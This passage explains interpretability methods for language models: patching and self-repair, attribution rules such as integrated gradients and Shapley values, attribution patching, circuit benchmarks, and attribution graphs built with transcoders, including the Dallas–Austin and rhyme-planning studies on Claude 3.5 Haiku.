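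change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

In the earlier two-dimensional example, where removing the MLP block lowered the score by 0.83 instead of 1.53, the first term is +1.404 and the second is −2.236. Normalisation alone made up for almost half of the block's contribution. In real models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for roughly 30% of self-repair, but they warn that this figure is imprecise.

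Some neurons also compensate for a missing earlier component. Like B in the example above, they normally subtract part of what that component adds, and they stop when it is missing. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP block, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In a smaller model, different neurons compensated on different prompts, so removing a fixed set of them would not prevent the compensation.

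Patching can still identify important components, because self-repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. A component with a large effect will probably stand out even if self-repair hides 70% of that effect. Patching is more likely to miss components near the cut-off, particularly if self-repair hides the effects of some more than others.

### Why contributions and effects disagree

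Contributions did not predict the effects of patching in Nadaf's two reward models. The table lists the average rank correlations by what each pair of answers tests.

| What the pair tests | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Each correlation here comes from a single pair of answers, although Nadaf used about 695 pairs per model in other experiments. The exact values could easily change with other pairs. But McGrath and colleagues used the full set of 1,209 prompts and also found that the two measures disagreed in most layers of their language model.

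A component's contribution and the result of patching it can differ and both be correct, because they measure different effects. With normalisation held fixed, the contribution is approximately the direct effect of the component's presence, while a patch measures its total effect. Suppose an early component E adds nothing directly to the score but supplies information that a late component L needs in order to add 5. If L's output is missing, a backup component M uses the same information to add 4.

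| Component | Contribution | Drop in score when removed |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 5 |
| L | 5 | 1 |
| M | 0 | 0 |

The contributions and the removals are both correct, since L wrote the score, but the score would hardly change without L and would disappear without E. Nadaf's results on Skywork's helpfulness pair fit this pattern. The last three MLP blocks made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first two MLP blocks and the first attention layer had the largest effects.

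The two procedures also covered different parts of the text. Nadaf measured contributions only at the last token but patched every position present in both answers. Because the answers contain different words, patching often replaced one word's state with that of an unrelated word. Patching the first MLP block changed the score by 30.31, while the average gap between better and worse answers on helpfulness was 6.4. Some of that change may therefore reflect damage to the computation rather than information about which answer was better.

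### States the model never produces

A patch can create a state that never occurs on any real input. The model's response to that state may then reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even if every replacement value comes from a real input. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and the activations from real inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in the disc, but replacing the second number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it.

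Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that interchange interventions use only values that actual inputs produce, which is an advantage over replacing values with zeros or averages. However, although each replaced part is realistic, its combination with the rest of the network's state may not be.

Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which such an intervention gives a misleading result. It assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive and to class B otherwise. With negative values set to zero, the units are:

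- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

Each class has two ordinary activations. To turn B into A, the researchers add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
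| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network classifies both shifted activations as A, so the intervention appears to work. But it classifies the first as A only because of unit 3, which is inactive on every ordinary input. The example also shows the problem with averages, since the average of the two A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), makes all three units zero, and the network would classify it as B.

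Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention produce unusual states in real models too, but they don't conclude that findings from such interventions are wrong. An unusual state is harmless for many purposes if later layers aren't affected by what is unusual about it. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 5 doesn't affect the output. How serious the problem is also depends on the claim. In the small network, the shift changes the classification, which supports the claim that the direction can control the output, but not the claim that the network ordinarily distinguishes the classes this way.

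To reduce the risk, Rushing and Nanda recommend patching single paths, holding normalisation fixed or not replacing activations with zeros. Grant and colleagues studied a method that learns which directions to patch, and added a penalty for moving activations away from ordinary ones. In an artificial task, training on the penalty alone reduced a measure of the distance between patched and ordinary activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while the interventions still produced the expected output over 99% of the time. The penalty also reduced the distance in a 7-billion-parameter language model without making the interventions less accurate.

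A smaller distance between patched and ordinary states doesn't guarantee that a patch avoids unusual pathways, and Grant and colleagues have no general test for harmful ones. A patch may also look harmless in one context and change the output in another. In an extended version of their network, one patched state produces class A when a context variable is below 0.75 but class C when it is between 0.75 and 1. Ordinary states never produce C in that range. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far patched states are from ordinary ones and repeating each intervention in different contexts.

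## Dividing credit among many internal states

The effects of patching single states may not add up to the total change in the output, because one state's effect can depend on whether another is present. Testing every combination would measure these dependencies, but for the 64 attention and MLP parts of Nadaf's reward models, it would take about 16 trillion years at the reported speed. Researchers therefore need a rule for dividing credit that requires far fewer runs.

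### One function under five rules

Consider the function

y = min(1, a + b)

Suppose two internal states, a and b, are both 0 on a comparison input, called the baseline, and both 1 on the input of interest. The output also rises from 0 to 1 and, as with an OR gate, either state being 1 is enough to make the output 1.

Suppose y = min(1, a + b), where the internal states a and b both equal 1 and have baselines of 0. Resetting either state to 0 leaves y at 1, so each gets a credit of 0 if credit is measured by removal. If credit is instead measured by adding one state to the baseline, each gets a credit of 1, because either state alone raises y from 0 to 1. The credits therefore total 0 under the first test and 2 under the second, although y rose by 1.

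Gradient times input uses the slope of the output instead of a test. If x is the input and x′ the baseline, the credit for the i-th variable is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the derivative taken at x

At a = b = 1 the sum is 2, above the ceiling of 1, so small changes to a or b have no effect. Both slopes, and therefore both credits, are 0.

Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as

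IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the example, both variables equal t along the line, so y = min(1, 2t). The slope for each variable is 1 until t reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.5, so each variable gets a credit of 0.5.

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games. It adds the variables to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the output. If v(S) is the output when only the variables in the set S have left their baseline values, then

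φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S that exclude i. In the order a, b, all the credit goes to a, and in the order b, a, it goes to b. Each again gets 0.5.

| Rule | a | b | Total | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one | 0 | 0 | 0 | How far does y fall without this variable? |
| Add one to the baseline | 1 | 1 | 2 | How far does y rise with only this variable? |
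| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 | How far would y fall if its present slope held all the way to the baseline? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | How much of the rise comes through this variable as all of them grow together? |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | How much does this variable add, averaged over all orders? |

The last two rules agree here only because a and b are equal. If b is 3 instead of 1, the sum reaches the ceiling at t = 0.25, and integrated gradients gives 0.25 to a and 0.75 to b. The Shapley values stay at 0.5 each, since either variable alone still brings y to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, where integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ and the Shapley rule splits it equally. They consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

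A proof that only one rule has certain good properties doesn't remove this choice. Integrated gradients is the only rule that follows a single path from baseline to input and always gives interchangeable variables equal credit, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of rules and the path in advance. The Shapley value also has a uniqueness proof, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that researchers apply it in many ways, which give very different results. Some versions give credit to variables the model never uses.

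The amount of computation required often determines which method is used. According to *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022), exact Shapley values for d variables depend on d × 2^(d−1) differences unless the function has a special structure. Integrated gradients typically needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations, regardless of the number of variables.

A network computes its internal states from its input, so researchers applying integrated gradients to those states usually move the input embeddings gradually from one prompt's to the other's and record the output's slope with respect to the internal state at each step. A common shortcut then multiplies the average slope by the state's total change. Arora and colleagues note that this is mathematically incorrect, and that the correct version, conductance, multiplies each step's slope by the state's change in that step.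 Suppose the input x goes from 0 to 1, the only internal state is h = x², and the output is h². The output rises by 1, and conductance credits all of it to h, but the shortcut credits h with only 0.67. The two methods seem to agree closely on language models.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses slopes to estimate the result of patching every component at once. If M is the output score, a is an activation and a′ is its value on another prompt, the estimate is

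estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇M

where the gradient ∇M lists the derivatives of M with respect to each number in a. The method needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates all the derivatives together. Apart from the sign, it is gradient times input with the other prompt as the baseline.

In the example with a = b = 1, attribution patching correctly predicts that removing either variable changes nothing, so a better estimate wouldn't reveal the redundancy. The estimate is wrong when the output doesn't change linearly between the original and patched values. For example, if both variables start at 0 and a patch sets a to 3, the initial slope of 1 gives an estimated rise of 3, but y stops at 1.

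Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found this kind of overestimate in a small model that completes Python docstrings. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Even so, on two of three tasks they were better than ACDC, a much slower search that uses real patches, at recovering circuits that people had already mapped. Rough estimates can evidently be good enough to separate important connections from unimportant ones.

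Some errors are more serious because they hide an important component altogether. Attention often saturates, meaning that a head puts nearly all its weight on one position. If that weight is 0.999, the slope of the softmax is only about 0.001. A patch that lowers the position's score by 10 is then estimated to reduce the weight by 0.01, when it actually reduces it by 0.96. *AtP* (2024) therefore recalculates the softmax exactly and uses gradients only for the later steps. It also randomly drops parts of the backward calculation so that a component's large positive and negative effects no longer nearly cancel.

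Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

corrected effect = δ · ∇M + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is a′ − a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, which measure how the slope changes. For example, let M = a² and change a from 1 to 2. The true effect is 3, the first estimate is 2 and the correction is 1. The ratio of the correction's size to the first estimate's size is 0.5, so the error may be about half as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang propose screening all components using little compute and correcting only those with a high ratio. On Llama 3.1 8B, dividing the patch into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82%.

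Their results also indicate that fixing the calculation only at the patched component leaves most of the error in place. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own function, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

### What attributions cannot reveal

At a = b = 1 with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients and Shapley values give 0.5 to each variable for both the original function, min(1, a + b), and a plain average, y = (a + b)/2. But setting a to 0 lowers the average by 0.5 and leaves min(1, a + b) unchanged, so someone who saw only the attributions couldn't tell which function they came from.

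Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any attribution rule with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, then each variable gets the credit it would get from its own function alone.

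Integrated gradients and SHAP, a common Shapley method, have both. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood, and that the possible models include functions that can vary freely outside it, as ordinary neural networks can.

Under these conditions, no test that uses only the attributions can reliably tell how the output responds when a variable changes slightly from its current value. If a test is guaranteed to detect one kind of response at least 80% of the time, it also gives a false alarm at least 80% of the time for some models with the other kind, so in the worst case it does no better than random guessing.

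One variable is enough to show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between. Three functions with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1 then get the same attribution:

| Function | Attribution at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | Output rises |
| min(1, 2x) | 1 | No change |
| 4x up to x = 0.5, then 3 − 2x | 1 | Output falls |

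Linearity extends the argument to models with many variables.

The theorem describes the worst case, so attribution methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They tried to infer from the attributions whether raising or lowering a variable would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

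Several approaches avoid the theorem's limits. For linear models, most methods recover the model's behaviour correctly. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Researchers can also run the model on many changed inputs, which is in effect what patching does for internal states. For ten variables and a function whose slope never exceeds 1, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the variables moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A method can also directly optimise the result the researcher wants instead of trying to divide credit fairly.

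### Matryoshka attribution

Mask learning takes this last approach. It partly replaces each component's output, and each component's weight α sets how much of its original output remains. Gradient descent then adjusts these weights to preserve the model's answer, usually with a penalty for keeping many components. Training can be unstable and sensitive to the size of the penalty, and each circuit size needs its own training run.

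Arora and colleagues instead learn one ordering of the components that should work at every size. Their algorithm, Matryoshka attribution, gives each component i a score sᵢ, initially 0, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random budget k between 1 and n − 1, where n is the number of components, and a pair of prompts with different answers.
2. Give each component the weight αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), which σ keeps between 0 and 1 as in a linear probe. Choose the constant c so that the weights add up to k.
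3. Run the model on one prompt, mixing each component's own output with its output on the other prompt according to these weights.
4. Measure how well the model still gives its original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to improve the result.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With k = 1, the weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With k = 2, they are about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget k, so the smaller circuits are contained in the larger ones. After training, the researcher ranks the components by score and keeps the top k.

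With y = min(1, a + b), the only possible budget is k = 1. Any split of this budget between a and b gives y = 1, so the algorithm leaves their scores tied. A tie is sensible for deciding which to keep first, but it doesn't measure how much credit either deserves.

The scores are neither complete nor linear. Adding the same number to all of them leaves the weights unchanged, so their sum has no meaning. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, but the scores are still closely related to integrated gradients. After a single step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are proportional to integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path, measured relative to their average. Further training lets the scores reflect how components work together.

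A single ranking of components can't always give the best circuit at every size. Suppose component A alone recovers 60% of the output, while B and C recover all of it together but nothing separately. If pairing A with B or C recovers no more than A alone, the best circuit of size one is A and the best of size two is B and C. This may matter little in practice, because Arora and colleagues found that two older methods, which learn a separate mask for each size, also produced nearly nested circuits.

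### Scoring a circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods. Its circuit track covers four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of task. One is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The others are arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. A private test set prevents researchers from fitting their methods to the answers.

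The benchmark replaces everything outside a circuit C with activations from another prompt. It then calculates the circuit's faithfulness, in the narrow sense of how well it reproduces the model's preference for the right answer:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the other prompt's answer, N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit. As with the percentage effect of a single patch, f is the share of the gap between the two that C recovers. Plotting f against circuit size gives the faithfulness curve, which the benchmark samples at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model. Two scores summarise it:

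- CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

Matryoshka attribution ranked first on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, and led on every combination of model and task. A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would score about 1. Circuits can score higher by leaving out components that work against the right answer.

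Arora and colleagues criticise CPR on two grounds, even though their method leads on it:

- Logit differences have no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can make up for poor faithfulness at others.
- The sampled sizes are spaced roughly logarithmically, but the area is measured on a linear scale, so large circuits dominate. A random ordering gets about 0.25 just because faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1 between half the model and all of it.

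Neglecting small circuits is a serious weakness if they produce much of a model's output. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover a model's top prediction, and 1% recovered 40 to 60% of the probability it assigned. Yet circuits of up to 1% of the model take up only 1% of the width of the CPR curve.

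Arora and colleagues therefore propose another score, compactness. It measures how often the circuit still prefers the original answer, giving equal weight to each tenfold increase in circuit size. On this score, Matryoshka attribution was ahead of integrated gradients for some kinds of components and slightly behind for others. Drawing small budgets more often during training put it ahead, but lowered its CPR. Its large lead on the leaderboard thus reflects how well it finds circuits that perform the task well, more than how well it finds small ones.

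A high CPR also doesn't mean that a circuit behaves like the model. A curve that averages 5.6 is on average at least 4.6 away from 1, so the same circuits would get a CMD of 4.6 or worse. Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task, including what works against the right answer. But *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that CMD can penalise a correct finding. A method that identifies a strongly harmful component will include it early, which lowers faithfulness and worsens the score.

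### Circuits depend on the examples

Most methods average their scores over a dataset and return one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the dataset contains two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box. They found circuits in Llama 3.1 8B using integrated gradients and kept the top 5% of connections.

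| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits barely worked on each other's examples, but the mixed dataset produced a single circuit that worked on both. Of its connections, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit therefore seems to combine two mechanisms, which can't be inferred from its high faithfulness.

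A circuit found on one version of a task can fail on another version of the same task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of circuits across three models. Each circuit worked on the other variant's examples in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on retrieving the eighth.

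A one-way result may just mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and more, so the 7 pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Even the circuits in those pairs shared many connections. Their median overlap (shared connections as a fraction of all connections in either circuit) was 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions.

The choice of comparison prompt matters here, as it does for a single patch. Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing a name in the "Mary and John" sentence with a random one changes the task to preferring the right name over a random name. Components that only recognise which names are in the sentence could then count as part of the circuit.

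Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before looking for circuits. Their method records which connections get the most credit on each example, groups examples with similar patterns, and finds a circuit for each group. It completely separated different tasks in all three mixtures they tried. It also mostly separated the variants in the 7 pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other's examples, although the researchers set the number of groups. The resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants in 4 of those pairs, compared with 2 under random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

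## Tracing chains of features from input to output

A circuit identifies the components behind a behaviour, usually across many examples, but not what each component represents. An attribution graph covers a single prompt in finer detail. Its nodes are mostly features, which a person can often name, and its edges (arrows) show how much each feature raised or lowered later features and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these graphs.

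### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoders show which features are present in an activation, but not how one feature leads to another. For example, one autoencoder might find a "Dallas" feature in the vector that enters an MLP block, and another might find a "Texas" feature in the vector that leaves it. The block's thousands of neurons each apply a non-linear function, so the effect of "Dallas" on "Texas" depends on whatever else is in the input vector.

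A transcoder is a second network that takes the block's input and predicts the block's output using only a few active features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output when it is active. A researcher can find out how one feature affects a later one by comparing the first feature's decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector, without analyzing the block's neurons.

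Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. The matrices E and D hold the encoder and decoder vectors. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

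Training minimises the squared error, summed over layers, plus a penalty of

λ × tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

for each feature i, where dᵢ joins all of its decoder vectors into one, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strong they are. If c × ‖dᵢ‖ is 1, for example, raising a feature's strength from 1 to 3 raises tanh only from 0.76 to 0.995. Multiplying by the decoder's length does the same job as fixing the length of a sparse autoencoder's directions.

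The cross-layer design makes graphs simpler. If a model strengthens the same information in five successive MLP blocks, five separate transcoders would each need a feature for it, while a cross-layer transcoder needs only one. However, a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute to train. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features.

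### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction and call the result a replacement model. They tested one with 10 million features on an 18-layer research model. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence, so easy continuations did not inflate the result. The replacement model often fails to give the answer a researcher wants to explain, partly because errors in early layers compound in later ones.

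For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which differs from the general one in three ways:

- It adds an error term to each predicted MLP output, equal to the difference from the true output on that prompt.
- It freezes the attention patterns, which are the weights that heads use to average over earlier positions, at their values in the original model.
- It also freezes the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide.

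The local model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. This match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. A local model built from a transcoder with useless features would also match, but with very large error terms. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. Testing whether the mechanisms agree requires changing something in both models and comparing how they respond.

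### Calculating an edge

Once attention and normalisation are frozen, the path from one feature's decoder to another's encoder is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's strength. The weight w(s→t) is the dot product of two vectors. One is the source's decoder vector after the frozen attention heads and the residual stream have carried it to the target, and the other is the target's encoder vector. If the source writes to several layers before the target, the weight is the sum over those layers.

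Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and a "say Austin" feature at the last position has the encoder vector (1, −1). A "Texas" feature at an earlier position has strength 2 and the decoder vector (1, 0.5). One attention head gives that position a weight of 0.6 and copies the vector unchanged, so the edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" is 2 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A "say a capital" feature at the last position has strength 1 and the decoder vector (2, 0.5), so its edge is 1 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.5. If all other sources add 0.2, the total input to "say Austin" is 0.6 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 2.3.

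The edges into each feature in the graph always add up to its input before the threshold, by the same algebra that splits a reward model's score into contributions. Like those contributions, an edge can differ from the effect of removing its source. If "say Austin" has a threshold of 2, removing "Texas" lowers its input from 2.3 to 1.7 and switches it off. Its strength falls by 2.3, although the edge was 0.6.

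Token embeddings and error terms also act as sources, and the output logits are the final targets. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. If much of the influence on an answer comes from error nodes, the graph leaves that part of the answer unexplained.

About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning step keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. With the default settings, it typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Researchers then label the features and group related ones by hand into "supernodes".

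### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could do this by first identifying Texas and then recalling its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

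The graph contains both routes:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general.
- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together promote "Austin", partly through "say Austin" features.
- A shortcut runs from "Dallas" directly to "say Austin", without passing through "Texas".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. They chose the labels and groups first, then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" mostly unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the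 model to give completions that were not capitals.

Lindsey and colleagues also made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places that aren't US states worked too, although some required stronger activation. They suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt.

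The swap is the best evidence for the two-step route. Inhibition pushes features to values they never take in ordinary use, so a change in the answer could come from general damage to the computation, but such damage would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. However, the swap doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes to the ordinary answer, because an intervention strong enough to change the answer may outweigh the shortcut.

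An intervention's effects on other features are weaker evidence than they seem. Lindsey and colleagues apply each intervention up to a chosen layer and hold earlier activations at fixed values, which guarantees that features before that layer respond as the graph predicts. Later features can respond differently, because a mechanism missing from the graph may overwhelm the predicted effect, or a chain of several steps in the graph may not exist in the original model. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

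### Planning a rhyme

An attribution graph can also show when a model chooses a word. Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" in a couplet by Haiku whose first line ends in "grab it". The graph led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

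To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature, at one token position at a time. The intervention affected the last word only when they applied it at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

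These examples are among the method's successes. The researchers estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They were judging their own method and had no fixed criterion for insight.

### Explaining where attention goes

One reason for failure is that the original graphs take the attention patterns as given. They can show that a head carried information from one word to another, but not why the head attended to the first word. For example, Haiku correctly chose option B when asked whether World War II ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. The graph had a strong edge from the letter "B" in the prompt to the output "B", but this doesn't explain why the model copied "B" rather than "A" or "C".

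Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting each attention score into pairs of features. This works because the score is the dot product of a query and a key, and both are linear in the stream vectors. If the query position contains features d₁, d₂, … with strengths f₁, f₂, …, and the key position contains the same features with strengths g₁, g₂, …, then

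score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢ · W dⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term measures how much one feature at the query position and one at the key position together raise or lower the score.

Suppose the last position has a "give an answer" feature of strength 2, and the position of "1945" has a "correct answer" feature of strength 1.5 and a "year" feature of strength 1. The head's matrix W gives a value of 1 to the pairing of "give an answer" with "correct answer", and 0.1 to its pairing with "year". The score for "1945" is then 2 × 1.5 × 1 + 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 3.2. Two wrong years have the same "year" feature but no "correct answer" feature, so each scores 0.2. If these were the only three positions, softmax would give "1945" about 91% of the attention.

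Kamath and colleagues found that some attention heads in Haiku attend to "correct answer" features in general, and more strongly when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer. To test this, they suppressed these features on the correct option, B, and added them to a wrong option, which shifted the model's prediction towards the wrong option.

They also studied how the model copies a name that it has seen before. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it predicts "Sally". The explanation has two stages:

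1. At the first "Sally", some heads look for a title before a name and copy information from "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads look for names, and in particular for names of aunts and uncles. They attend to "Sally" and copy it.

When the researchers stopped the second group of heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. They had to intervene on 3 to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of those other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

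An attention score doesn't fully explain an attention pattern, because softmax normalizes scores across positions. A head may attend to one word only because something lowered the scores of the others. The method also calculates those negative terms, but researchers have to look for the important ones by hand.

A graph also needs to record which attention heads carried each edge. This is difficult with transcoders because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers. This change makes edges through MLP blocks nonlinear, so they may be harder to interpret or valid only for the exact prompt. The researchers accepted this because two alternative designs accumulated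 so much reconstruction error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

### Labelling graphs automatically

Reading and grouping hundreds of features takes experts a lot of time and depends on their judgement. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate both steps. Their system works with any method of building the graph, but they used graphs whose nodes are the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

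*ADAG* describes each neuron by two lists of numbers. One gives the share of the neuron's activation that comes from each earlier token, and the other gives the neuron's contribution to each of the most likely next tokens. It computes both as gradient times activation, with non-linear steps frozen. Earlier methods rely mainly on the text just before a neuron is active, but in a test on ordinary text, the preceding eight tokens explained neurons well only in the first three layers.

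The system puts two neurons in the same group if both lists are similar. It measures each similarity by the cosine of the angle between the lists, sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2uv / (u + v)

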